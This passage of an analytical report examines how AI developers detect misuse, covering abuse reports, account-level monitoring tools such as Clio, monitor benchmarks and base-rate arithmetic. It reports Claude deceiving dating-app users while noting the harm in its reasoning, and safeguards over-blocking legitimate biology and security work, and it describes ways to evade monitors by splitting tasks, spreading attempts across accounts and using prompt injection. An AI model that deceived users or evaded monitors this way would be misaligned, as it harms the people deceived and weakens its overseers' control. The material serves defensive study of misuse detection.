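Anthropic found much the same in its own influence cases. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded. Anthropic put that operation in the second category. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth because it could broadcast its material every day on a local radio station, which gave it the audience the French agency lacked.

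A person can be committed, well organised and good at using AI without being especially dangerous. To find out whether stronger safeguards have left a more dangerous group of misusers, a developer needs to look at what those people could do outside the chat window, including whom they can reach and what equipment they have. The developer's logs may contain only part of that information.

Google has a wider view of hacking because its threat reports draw on misuse of its Gemini models and also on Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates attacks after they happen. An attacker who left Gemini for another model could still turn up in a Mandiant investigation.

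Google's reports describe a rapid change in how hackers use AI. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers using AI to save time on researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, Google was describing a shift to "industrial-scale" use. In November, it reported that hackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. CyberInsider describes a case from Google's third-quarter report in which a criminal built and launched a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours.

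Google has found that state-backed hackers and ordinary criminals are both using AI in this way, SecurityWeek reports. This supports Anthropic's view that the two groups now resemble each other, and some of the evidence comes from outside any AI company's chat logs. But the findings cover attackers in general, without separating people who kept using a model after its developer strengthened its safeguards from people who never faced strong safeguards.

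### Why the most notable cases can mislead

Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse." Choosing cases this way is sensible for warning other companies about new methods, but it makes the reports poor evidence of how the whole group of misusers has changed.

Suppose a company has 10,000 misusers and publishes its six most alarming cases. It then strengthens its safeguards, and 9,500 casual misusers leave. If the people behind those six cases stay, its next report could look the same as if nobody had left. A reader who sees only the six cases can't tell whether the stronger safeguards worked.

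As more people use AI, the worst cases in abuse reports will tend to get worse, even if safeguards stay the same. The six most dangerous people in a group of 100,000 will usually be more dangerous than the six most dangerous in a group of 10,000, even if the average person is the same in both. Better models and more experienced investigators also tend to make the reported cases more alarming.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their abuse reports around selected cases, and none of the reports gives the rate of misuse attempts before and after safeguards were strengthened. A useful rate would be the number of accounts per 100,000 that tried a certain kind of misuse, measured the same way both times and broken down by how dangerous the people were. Without those numbers, the reports can show that dangerous people still use AI services, but not that stronger safeguards have made them a larger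 share of misusers.

Outsiders have noticed this gap. Martin writes that security experts mostly welcomed Anthropic's September report but that it lacks wider figures on the scale of misuse. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. The complaint is partly right, though its source has little authority.

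Security teams can check some of the hacking evidence because Anthropic published technical traces of several attacks, such as internet addresses, that they can look for in their own systems. Martin contrasts this with OpenAI's reporting. Microsoft investigated the hotel Wi-Fi attacks separately. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the radio operation.

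Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 832 risk scores or the absence of hacking on Fable, because that would require access to the accounts, including those the company examined and left out. Anthropic also has an interest in both results. The first makes its models look powerful enough to worry about, and the second makes its newest safeguards look effective. Combs notes that critics already accuse AI companies of spreading alarm to show off their products. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want outside checks, but it isn't evidence that either result is false.

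Too much suspicion could leave the public with less information. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated and published them. He warned that companies will stop sharing this information unless someone rewards or requires it. A rule could require companies to report the number of attempts as well as the most striking cases, and to let an independent auditor examine a random sample of accounts.

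## How account-level monitoring works

Abuse reports can cover only the misuse that a company notices. People send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than Anthropic's staff could read, so software has to pick out the few accounts for staff to check. The software combines records of blocked requests with other signals, condenses each account's activity into a short summary, and looks for accounts that behave alike.

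### Signals from requests and accounts

The simplest account-level measure is a violation rate, the share of an account's requests that a classifier flags. Calculating it takes little extra computation, because the classifiers have already checked the requests.

Other signals don't depend on a classifier blocking a request. Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical usage and looks into unusual spikes. It also checks its records against outside information, such as industry reports, and watches social media and hacker forums. These signals matter most when the classifiers don't block the work, as happened with the two toxin researchers.

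A violation rate can miss harm even if the classifiers work well. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each click separately gives each one a low score, so the average stays low even after a thousand clicks.

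### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization for such cases. It first used the method to monitor "computer use", a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer desktop.

A model first summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, while its summary is a few hundred tokens long. The summary records what the user seemed to want, any real-world effects and details such as the language used.

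Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt. A model reads them together, usually for one user at a time, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites particular interactions as evidence. The model also uses written definitions and examples to assign the user to a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews the account.

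The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that isn't on the list. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which Anthropic hadn't thought to include.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Those are good results, but they don't measure how many misusers the system finds. Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the harm tiers matched human judgment but published no figures. Apart from known red-teamers, the worst behaviour they had found by early 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

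### A running score

A developer can also keep a score for each account and update it with every request. This score can trigger a warning or a review while the person is still active, unlike the risk scores that Anthropic gave to 832 banned accounts.

A simple version, with invented numbers, adds one point for each suspicious request and lets old points fade by 10 percent a day:

today's score = 0.9 × yesterday's score + today's suspicious requests

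Someone who makes five suspicious requests in one afternoon reaches 5 points and is down to 2.4 a week later. Someone who makes one every day passes 6 points on the ninth day and keeps climbing towards 10. If reviews start at 6 points, only the second person is reviewed. Slower fading would catch people who misuse the system less often, but it would also keep old incidents in the scores of people who had done nothing suspicious since.

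The developer also has to decide what to count. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors fail mainly because they keep no record from one session to the next, and that they should track what a user has managed to produce over time instead of guessing at intent. Suppose a user has obtained a copy of a bank's login page, a script that saves whatever visitors type and a program that sends thousands of emails. They have most of what a phishing campaign needs, whatever reason they gave for each piece. A company that runs phishing drills for its staff would collect the same three pieces, so a high score on this measure justifies reviewing the account but not banning it.

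### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

Summaries and scores for one account can't show that fifty other accounts are doing the same thing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the system Anthropic uses to look for such groups.

In Clio, a model first notes the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then converts the topic descriptions into numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers, and uses them to group the conversations. A model gives each group a title and a short summary, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that staff can browse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 percent into the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

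Anthropic uses Clio for research into how people use Claude and, with fewer privacy protections, for enforcement. For research, Clio's models leave out private details, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. For enforcement, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, because they would hide the small groups its investigators are looking for. It also lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

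| Tool | What staff see | Traceable to an account? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio for research | Titles and summaries of large groups of conversations | No | Analysts, and some outside researchers since August 2026 |
| Clio for safety | Groups of any size | Yes | A small number of authorised staff |
| Hierarchical summarization | A report on one user, with citations to the original exchanges | Yes | Anthropic's Safeguards team |

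Clio helped Anthropic find many accounts generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded the accounts were working together and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third case, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

Staff can also use Clio to find a classifier's mistakes, by looking for groups of conversations where the classifier's result differs from a second model's rating of how worrying the conversations are. Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. If such flags fed into a running score, a player who often had these discussions could end up under review.

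Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. This matters if hardening works as hoped, because Clio can find a group of a thousand casual misusers asking for similar things but may miss ten determined people with ten different projects. Clio would still help if those ten people each ran many accounts.

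The research version may also reveal more than Anthropic intended. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held artificial medical conversations. An outsider who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data, recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, though the share fell as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, commissioned an outside audit that couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outsiders who add conversations. The enforcement version is meant to identify accounts, so users' privacy there depends mainly on who has access.

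### From a flag to an investigation

Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a Clio group alone. With hierarchical summarization, a reviewer first reads the report on the user. If the report seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites to check whether the evidence is real, and a random sample of the others to check whether that evidence is typical of the account.

When OpenAI investigates serious cases more closely, it rates the overall risk against set criteria. Investigators can also start with a question instead of a flag. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few could also have had military uses. Software could narrow the search to these projects, but assessing them still required someone who understood the biology.

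All of this depends on stored conversations, which many business customers don't want an AI company to keep. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The software sends any flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The system entered public beta on November 24, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

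Sending flags to the customer should work well against a thief with a stolen password or an employee who breaks the rules, because the customer wants to catch them too. It protects much less if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, since they may receive the flags.

### 2.36 million ordinary messages

The Chinese dating-app studio shows how much a request filter can miss. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 fake users on the studio's apps and talked to at least 25,000 real people. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from Claude in that time, or roughly 500 per persona. The studio claimed that everyone on its apps was human, and users paid to keep the conversations going.

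The messages a filter would have checked were flirting or questions about a stranger's weekend. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. A filter that blocked these messages would also have blocked much of the role-play on the service.

Someone who looks at the accounts together has more evidence. The personas were instructed never to admit that they were automated, and they moved each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. The studio also used Claude to build the apps. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. If that happened in one message in 10,000, it would have left about 236 warnings in two weeks. A summary of the whole account could bring together these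 warnings, which are easy to dismiss one at a time.

The pattern still wouldn't prove fraud, because an honest companion app might also run thousands of personas under one set of instructions. Unlike fraud victims, the honest app's customers know they are talking to software. Claude's logs don't show whether customers know this, so an investigator would have to look at the app itself and how it is advertised.

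The case shows what account-level monitoring could catch, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it first found the network, so it's unclear whether summaries or Clio caught it. Nearly all the accounts were connected to Chinese relays, services that pass many people's requests to a model through accounts those people don't own. Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, without understanding what the messages are for.

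Other cases in the same report also required looking beyond individual requests. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude for price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents to get restricted goods to Russian defence customers. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions.

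### Tests of monitors with a memory

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether remembering a user's earlier requests helps a monitor recognise a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts. They needed questions that well-protected models refuse and weak models can't answer, because otherwise a misuser would gain nothing from splitting the task. Of 4,800 candidate questions, 50 on biology passed every filter, along with some on cybersecurity.

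The models provided much more information when a task was split up. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them, and 50.6 percent when the researchers split the questions up. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses.

The researchers measured detection with AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a free classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on the jailbreaks and 0.76 on the split tasks.

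Brown and colleagues then let the monitor use a user's past requests. Software scored every request in a simulated user's history, which contained between 10 and 400 requests, and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious. A model then assessed those requests together to classify the user as harmful or not. The trained Llama Guard improved only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, which suggests that past requests help most when the model is capable enough to connect them.

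Even the better monitor would rank an innocent user above a harmful one about 14 percent of the time. The comparison was hard because the innocent users were also asking about sensitive science, which most of a real company's customers do not do. But the monitor also had advantages it might lack in practice. It had been trained on the attacks it would face, and it could connect all of a person's requests to one account. When harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history, every classifier flagged many more innocent people.

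The second test measured when monitors flag misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fake email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and forwards the stolen passwords at message 68. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the task, here between messages 25 and 68.

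The table shows results for split tasks with Gemma 4, an open Google model, as the monitor. Each monitor was allowed to wrongly flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judged by the overall purpose of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
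| The whole conversation so far, judged by the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% |

Memory within a conversation clearly helped the monitors find harmful transcripts. Their timing was poor almost entirely because they flagged too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag is a serious problem if it cuts off a legitimate task, but much less so if it only adds to an account's record. The right-hand column also somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed in advance, the scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

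The benchmark also included conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. But a developer monitoring accounts may want a record of refused requests, so the same flags could be useful for that purpose.

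What the monitor judges also matters when someone hides an instruction in an email or web page and the user's agent follows it, making the account holder a victim. A monitor that judged the overall purpose of the conversation detected these attacks barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while one that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985.

All of these figures come from artificial conversations, and the monitors' memory lasted only for one transcript, so the benchmark doesn't test monitoring across an account's sessions. Pramod and colleagues also note that good results don't show whether a monitor can catch people who deliberately try to fool it. A 10 percent false-positive rate would be unworkable on a large service, since it could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of every million harmless conversations, and misuse is rare.

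### Can monitoring make up for a model that people can jailbreak?

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the case for relying on monitoring. Redwood accepts that people may always be able to jailbreak the main model, and proposes making repeated misuse too risky instead. In the essay, Greenblatt calculated that a monitor with only a 5 percent chance of catching each request could still catch nearly everyone who needed to make 100 requests.

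For biology, the developer would remove the most dangerous material from its general model's training data. A separate service would offer a model with full biological knowledge at perhaps five times the price, only to people who had shown identification, such as a passport. Several different monitoring models would check the requests and answers. Human experts would read the most suspicious ones, ban anyone they caught attempting bioterrorism or a jailbreak, and refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

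A ban does little if the banned person can open a new account, so the scheme needs identity checks, which also make prosecution possible. Because a single failed attempt can end in a ban, an attacker can't keep experimenting until something works.

In the calculation, experts read the most suspicious 0.1 percent of requests. Making more requests raises the chance of review for innocent users as well as misusers. If each harmless request has a 0.1 percent chance of selection, a scientist who makes 100 requests has about a 10 percent chance of having at least one read, and a scientist who makes 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. The scheme depends on the experts quickly recognising legitimate work.

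Redwood also plans for many people trying to build biological weapons at once. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into such attempts using the company's models, the company would have to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable.

Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because a good general model will also be able to hack. Redwood would run cheap monitors on everything and have people read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01 percent. Bans would be weaker because identity checks may not be practical for every customer. Redwood suggests that companies tell users not to expect privacy when using powerful models.

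The monitors are AI models too, so people can fool them, and Greenblatt's calculation doesn't hold for someone who can do so reliably. Suppose 5 percent of attackers always trigger the monitor and the other 95 percent have a method that never does. The monitor would still catch 5 percent of requests on average, but only 5 percent of the attackers.

Redwood proposes using monitors that are unlikely to share a weakness. The monitors could use different models, be trained on different examples and be given different parts of the conversation, so that a trick that works on one fails on another. How much this helps depends on how different their mistakes are. If three monitors each miss 20 percent of harmful requests, fewer than 1 percent get past all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent do when they all miss the same requests.

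So the monitors need some robustness, though much less than a model that has to refuse every time. To catch 95 percent of people within 100 requests, they need to catch only about 3 percent of a skilled attacker's requests, provided that no attacker has a method that always works. Redwood would check this with red teams of biologists and AI experts who know roughly how the defences work. The scheme would pass if red-teamers who made about 50 varied bioterrorism requests were very likely to get caught. AISI's experts and FAR.AI's software measured how hard it was to get an answer, whereas this test would also measure whether the monitors caught the attempts.

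## Whether fewer casual attempts make detection easier

If stronger safeguards drive off most casual misusers, an account monitor has fewer of them to flag, and reviewers can spend more time on the other accounts it flags. But many of those accounts may belong to innocent people, because every monitor wrongly flags some ordinary accounts, and a large service still has millions of ordinary accounts after the casual misusers leave.

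### Rare misuse and false alarms

The base rate, *b*, is the share of all accounts that are actually misusing the model. Let *d* be the share of those accounts that the monitor flags, and let *f* be its false-positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. Out of *N* accounts, the monitor flags b × d × N misusers and (1 − b) × f × N innocent people. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are really misusing the model:

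Precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to accounts. *N* cancels out, so precision depends on how rare misuse is, not on the size of the service.

People often overlook the base rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

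Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection, which uses software to search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The example is a small network that logs a million entries a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten entries, would account for 20 of those entries. Suppose the software catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary entry in 100,000. About a third of its alarms are false, so its precision is about 66 percent. If it catches only 70 percent of the attacks, precision falls to about 58 percent. But if it wrongly flags one ordinary entry in 1,000, precision is only about 2 percent, even when it catches every attack.

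Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. Studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time, although nobody had tested this in computer security. A company that pays people to read flagged accounts can tolerate a larger share of false alarms than an officer with other duties can. But those reviewers may still read less carefully after finding nothing in a dozen accounts in a row.

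### An example with ten million accounts

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, including 10,000 casual misusers and 100 determined ones. Its monitor flags 80 percent of the casual misusers and 50 percent of the determined ones, who are more careful. Stronger safeguards then leave 1,000 casual and 80 determined misusers, while the total number of accounts stays the same. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates. All these numbers are invented.

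| | 0.1% false positives, before | 0.1% false positives, after | 0.001% false positives, before | 0.001% false positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers flagged | 8,000 | 800 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Determined misusers flagged | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Innocent users flagged | 9,990 | 9,999 | 100 | 100 |
| All flagged accounts | 18,040 | 10,839 | 8,150 | 940 |
| Precision | 45% | 8% | 99% | 89% |
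| Reviews per determined misuser found | 361 | 271 | 163 | 24 |

With the higher false-positive rate, reviewers have 40 percent fewer accounts to read, but precision drops from 45 to 8 percent. It drops because most of the people the safeguards drove away were misusers whom the monitor had been flagging correctly. For a developer that mainly wants to find determined misusers, the last row is more useful than precision. At ten minutes per account, finding one takes 45 hours of reading after hardening, compared with 60 before.

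With the lower false-positive rate, the review work falls from 27 hours to 4. Nearly all of the accounts flagged before hardening belonged to casual misusers, so most of that work disappears when they leave. If every casual misuser left, reviewers would read three or four accounts for each determined misuser they found. With the higher false-positive rate, they would still read 251 accounts per determined misuser, nearly all of them innocent.

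Determined misusers have also become slightly rarer, from one account in 100,000 to one in 125,000. If 40 of them had left instead of 20, then at the higher false-positive rate, reviewers would again have to review 361 accounts for each one they found. The public would be safer with fewer determined misusers, but the remaining ones would be no easier to find.

It is unclear whether any developer can get down to one wrongly flagged account in 100,000. Pramod and colleagues allowed the monitors in their benchmark to flag one harmless transcript in ten. But the rate that matters for staff is the one after all automated checks. A slower, more expensive model could reread the 10,839 accounts that the monitor flags after hardening. If it cleared 99 percent of the innocent accounts and mistakenly cleared a fifth of the misusers, staff would review about 770 accounts and find 32 determined misusers.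 That is again about 24 reviews for each determined misuser, though eight more would escape.

A developer can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Suppose a developer reviewed only accounts that its monitor had flagged in two separate weeks. If errors were independent from week to week, the false-positive rate would fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and the share of determined misusers caught would fall from 50 to 25 percent. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a security tester flagged for scanning a client's network this week will probably be doing similar work next week.

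### More attempts and more chances to get caught

The example assumes that the monitor catches the same share of determined misusers before and after hardening. Stronger safeguards could raise that share, because people need more attempts to get past them and any attempt can give them away. Greenblatt's calculation for 100 requests works for any number. If the monitor has a chance *p* of catching each attempt, its chance of catching someone who makes *n* attempts is:

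Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the monitor has a 2 percent chance of detecting each attempt, it catches 18 percent of people who need 10 attempts and 98 percent of those who need 200.

FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks gives an idea of how many more requests an attacker may need when safeguards are stronger. At eight requests per candidate, finding a universal jailbreak would take about 127 requests on average for Grok 4.5 and at least about 2,700 for the two best-protected models. A monitor with a 0.1 percent chance of catching each request would catch 12 percent of people who sent 127 requests and 93 percent of those who sent 2,700.

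Some of Anthropic's own tests also involve many attempts. In one, an automated attacker gets 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task, and backs up or starts again whenever a safeguard blocks it. A real attacker who worked this way from one account would leave a long record of blocked attempts.

Suppose the extra attempts raised the share of determined misusers caught from 50 to 90 percent. With the higher false-positive rate, reviewers would then read 151 accounts for each determined misuser they found, instead of 271. Driving off 9,000 casual misusers lowered that number by less, from 361 to 271, so making determined people try more often could help reviewers more.

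The formula assumes, as Greenblatt did, that attempts are independent. If half of the determined misusers instead face a 4 percent chance of detection on each attempt, and the other half use wording that the monitor never flags, the average is still 2 percent. After 10 attempts, the monitor has caught 17 percent of the whole group, almost the same as the formula predicts. After 200, it has caught 50 percent instead of 98, and further attempts barely raise that share. A developer that tested its monitor only on short series of attempts would miss this difference.

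A person can also spread the attempts over several accounts. If they make two attempts from each of 100 accounts, each account has about a 4 percent chance of being detected. The monitor would probably catch about four accounts, but the person could keep using the other 96 unless the developer linked the accounts.

Some determined misusers need few failed attempts, if any. A person who buys or copies a working jailbreak may get through on the first try. Someone who finds one through a long search stops triggering blocks once it works, so the developer must catch that person during the search or recognise the harmful work later. The two toxin researchers hardly needed a jailbreak. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research.

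If people like these make up more of the group after hardening, the monitor will catch a smaller share of it. With the higher false-positive rate in the example, a fall in that share from 50 to 30 percent would mean reviewers read 451 accounts for each determined misuser they found, up from 361 before hardening. If the share falls below about 38 percent, the loss of visible mistakes outweighs the benefit of having fewer casual misusers to review.

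### Fewer known cases and more innocent users blocked

Casual misusers can also help a developer, because the ones it catches provide examples for training its detectors. The imaginary developer that Clymer and colleagues describe, for example, retrains its models on the jailbreaks its output classifiers catch. In the example with 10 million accounts, hardening cuts the number of misusers the monitor correctly flags from 8,050 to 840, so the developer would have far fewer new cases to learn from.

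Having fewer casual attempts to train on may matter little for classifiers that check single requests, because a developer can build training data from written rules, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Casual attempts may also be poor examples of what determined people do.

Account monitors could be affected more, because a realistic record of someone's activity over several weeks is harder to invent. Developers also need real cases to check how well a monitor works. If a new monitor caught 20 of a developer's 40 known determined misusers, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 65 percent.

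A more serious problem is that stricter classifiers also block more innocent users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier added after the model's suspension in June blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the jailbreak Amazon found, but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Because Fable 5's safety margin is wide, Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of requests for low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols for research.

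These blocks are a poor basis for account monitoring if the developer counts them all equally. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If the figure was 4 percent and every session had the same chance, about a third of people who used the model ten times would have at least one block on their record. In reality, biologists and security professionals must be blocked more often than other users, perhaps almost every day. The safeguards initially blocked nearly all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. The August update cut these biology blocks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, so most of them had been on requests that the company later let Fable answer.

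In the example, a small rise in false alarms would cancel the benefit of hardening. If stricter classifiers raised the monitor's false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.136 percent, reviewers would again read 361 accounts for each determined misuser they found. If the rate started at the lower value of 0.001 percent, false alarms would have to become about 57 times as common to cancel the benefit.

A developer can reduce this problem by setting one boundary for blocking and another for review. It could block every doubtful request but record only those that looked clearly harmful. A determined misuser who kept to doubtful requests would then leave no record, so the developer might give those requests a small weight and review the account only when many had built up. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company's hacking safeguards may temporarily limit an account's access to a model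 once suspicious activity reaches certain levels, and the company then reviews the activity. OpenAI accepts that this will occasionally affect legitimate security researchers.

Figures on bans and appeals give outsiders only a rough idea of how often companies ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It reversed about 11 percent of appealed bans, up from about 3 percent in the second half of 2025, when it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The increase could mean that more of the bans were mistaken or that Anthropic had become more willing to reverse them.

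These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many innocent accounts are on the service and how many of them Anthropic wrongly flagged. Many people who lose an account by mistake may never appeal. The number of bans also doesn't show how common misuse is, because it includes people who broke other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

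### When a few accounts do most of the harm

Precision gives the same weight to a would-be mass murderer as to someone writing a crude scam email, so a developer deciding whether to pay for individual reviews also needs to know how much harm each review could prevent.

Suppose each casual misuser in the example would do 1 unit of harm, each determined misuser would do 1,000, and catching them prevents all of it. With the higher false-positive rate, the average review prevents 3.2 units of harm before hardening and 3.8 after, even though precision falls from 45 to 8 percent. With the lower false-positive rate, the average review prevents 7 units before hardening and 43 after.

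With the higher false-positive rate, hardening the safeguards makes each review more valuable only if a determined misuser does more than about 400 times as much harm as a casual one. With the lower rate, the threshold is about four times.

AI companies' abuse reports don't show what share of the total harm comes from the worst accounts, but researchers have measured how concentrated some kinds of abuse are on social media. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that, in a group of 664,391 registered US voters, 2,107 people (0.3 percent) posted 80 percent of the group's links to fake news sites during the 2020 election.

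About 5 percent of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers," who supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues conclude that measures aimed at such a small group could greatly reduce exposure to fake news while affecting very few people.

The supersharers were not especially sophisticated. Their average age was 58, and most of their posts were retweets, which they seem to have made by hand. At most about 7 percent of the supersharers were bots. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest that many of them escaped Twitter's purges of fake accounts because they didn't automate their posts. A monitor that looks for technical skill could similarly miss a persistent misuser who uses an AI model in an ordinary way.

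The heaviest spreaders of low-credibility content can be fairly easy to find. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* uses simple measures to predict the top spreaders several months ahead. If AI misuse were as predictable, a developer could choose accounts for closer review before they had done most of their harm.

*Conspiratorial Claims and Institutional Distrust in Canada's Online Ecosystem* (Desblancs-Patel, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that influence can be even more concentrated than activity. Among 14 million posts from relevant accounts on four platforms, 100 users wrote 68 percent of the posts that made conspiratorial claims and received 90 percent of the views. Reviewing the accounts with the widest reach would therefore cover more of the likely harm than their share of posts suggests.

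Whether abuse appears concentrated in a few accounts also depends on what researchers count as abuse. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, used Reddit data in which software estimated what share of readers would find each comment severely toxic. With a threshold of 90 percent, 3.1 percent of active accounts had posted a toxic comment in 18 months, compared with 33.1 percent of accounts with a threshold of 50 percent. Similarly, if an AI developer widens its definition of misuse, the misuse it finds may no longer seem to come from a small group.

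Reviewers can also choose the wrong accounts if they rank them by the share of their activity that is harmful. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where ten accounts produced 20.5 percent of all the toxic, manipulative or malicious content. The account that produced the most had a toxic share of 35 percent, lower than that of several smaller producers, two of which were above 93 percent. Ranking accounts by this share would have put those two ahead of the largest producer.

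On social media, the people who do the most harm tend to post a lot, which makes them easier to find. An AI misuser can do great harm with much less activity. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals in Anthropic's September report broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Greenblatt estimates that a small group trying to build a biological weapon might need only hundreds of requests, while the Chinese dating-app studio had Claude send 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Ranking accounts by volume would put the studio at the top and might miss the group entirely.

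Even when reviewers choose the right accounts, removing them may not reduce harm in proportion to their past activity. Twitter removed 70,000 accounts on January 8, 2021. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the affected vaccine-sceptical accounts became less active, but that the remaining posts spread further and contained worse information. An AI misuser doesn't need an audience on the AI service, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. Still, the Twitter result is a reason to measure harm after a ban instead of assuming that it all ends with the account.

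## When an account is not a person

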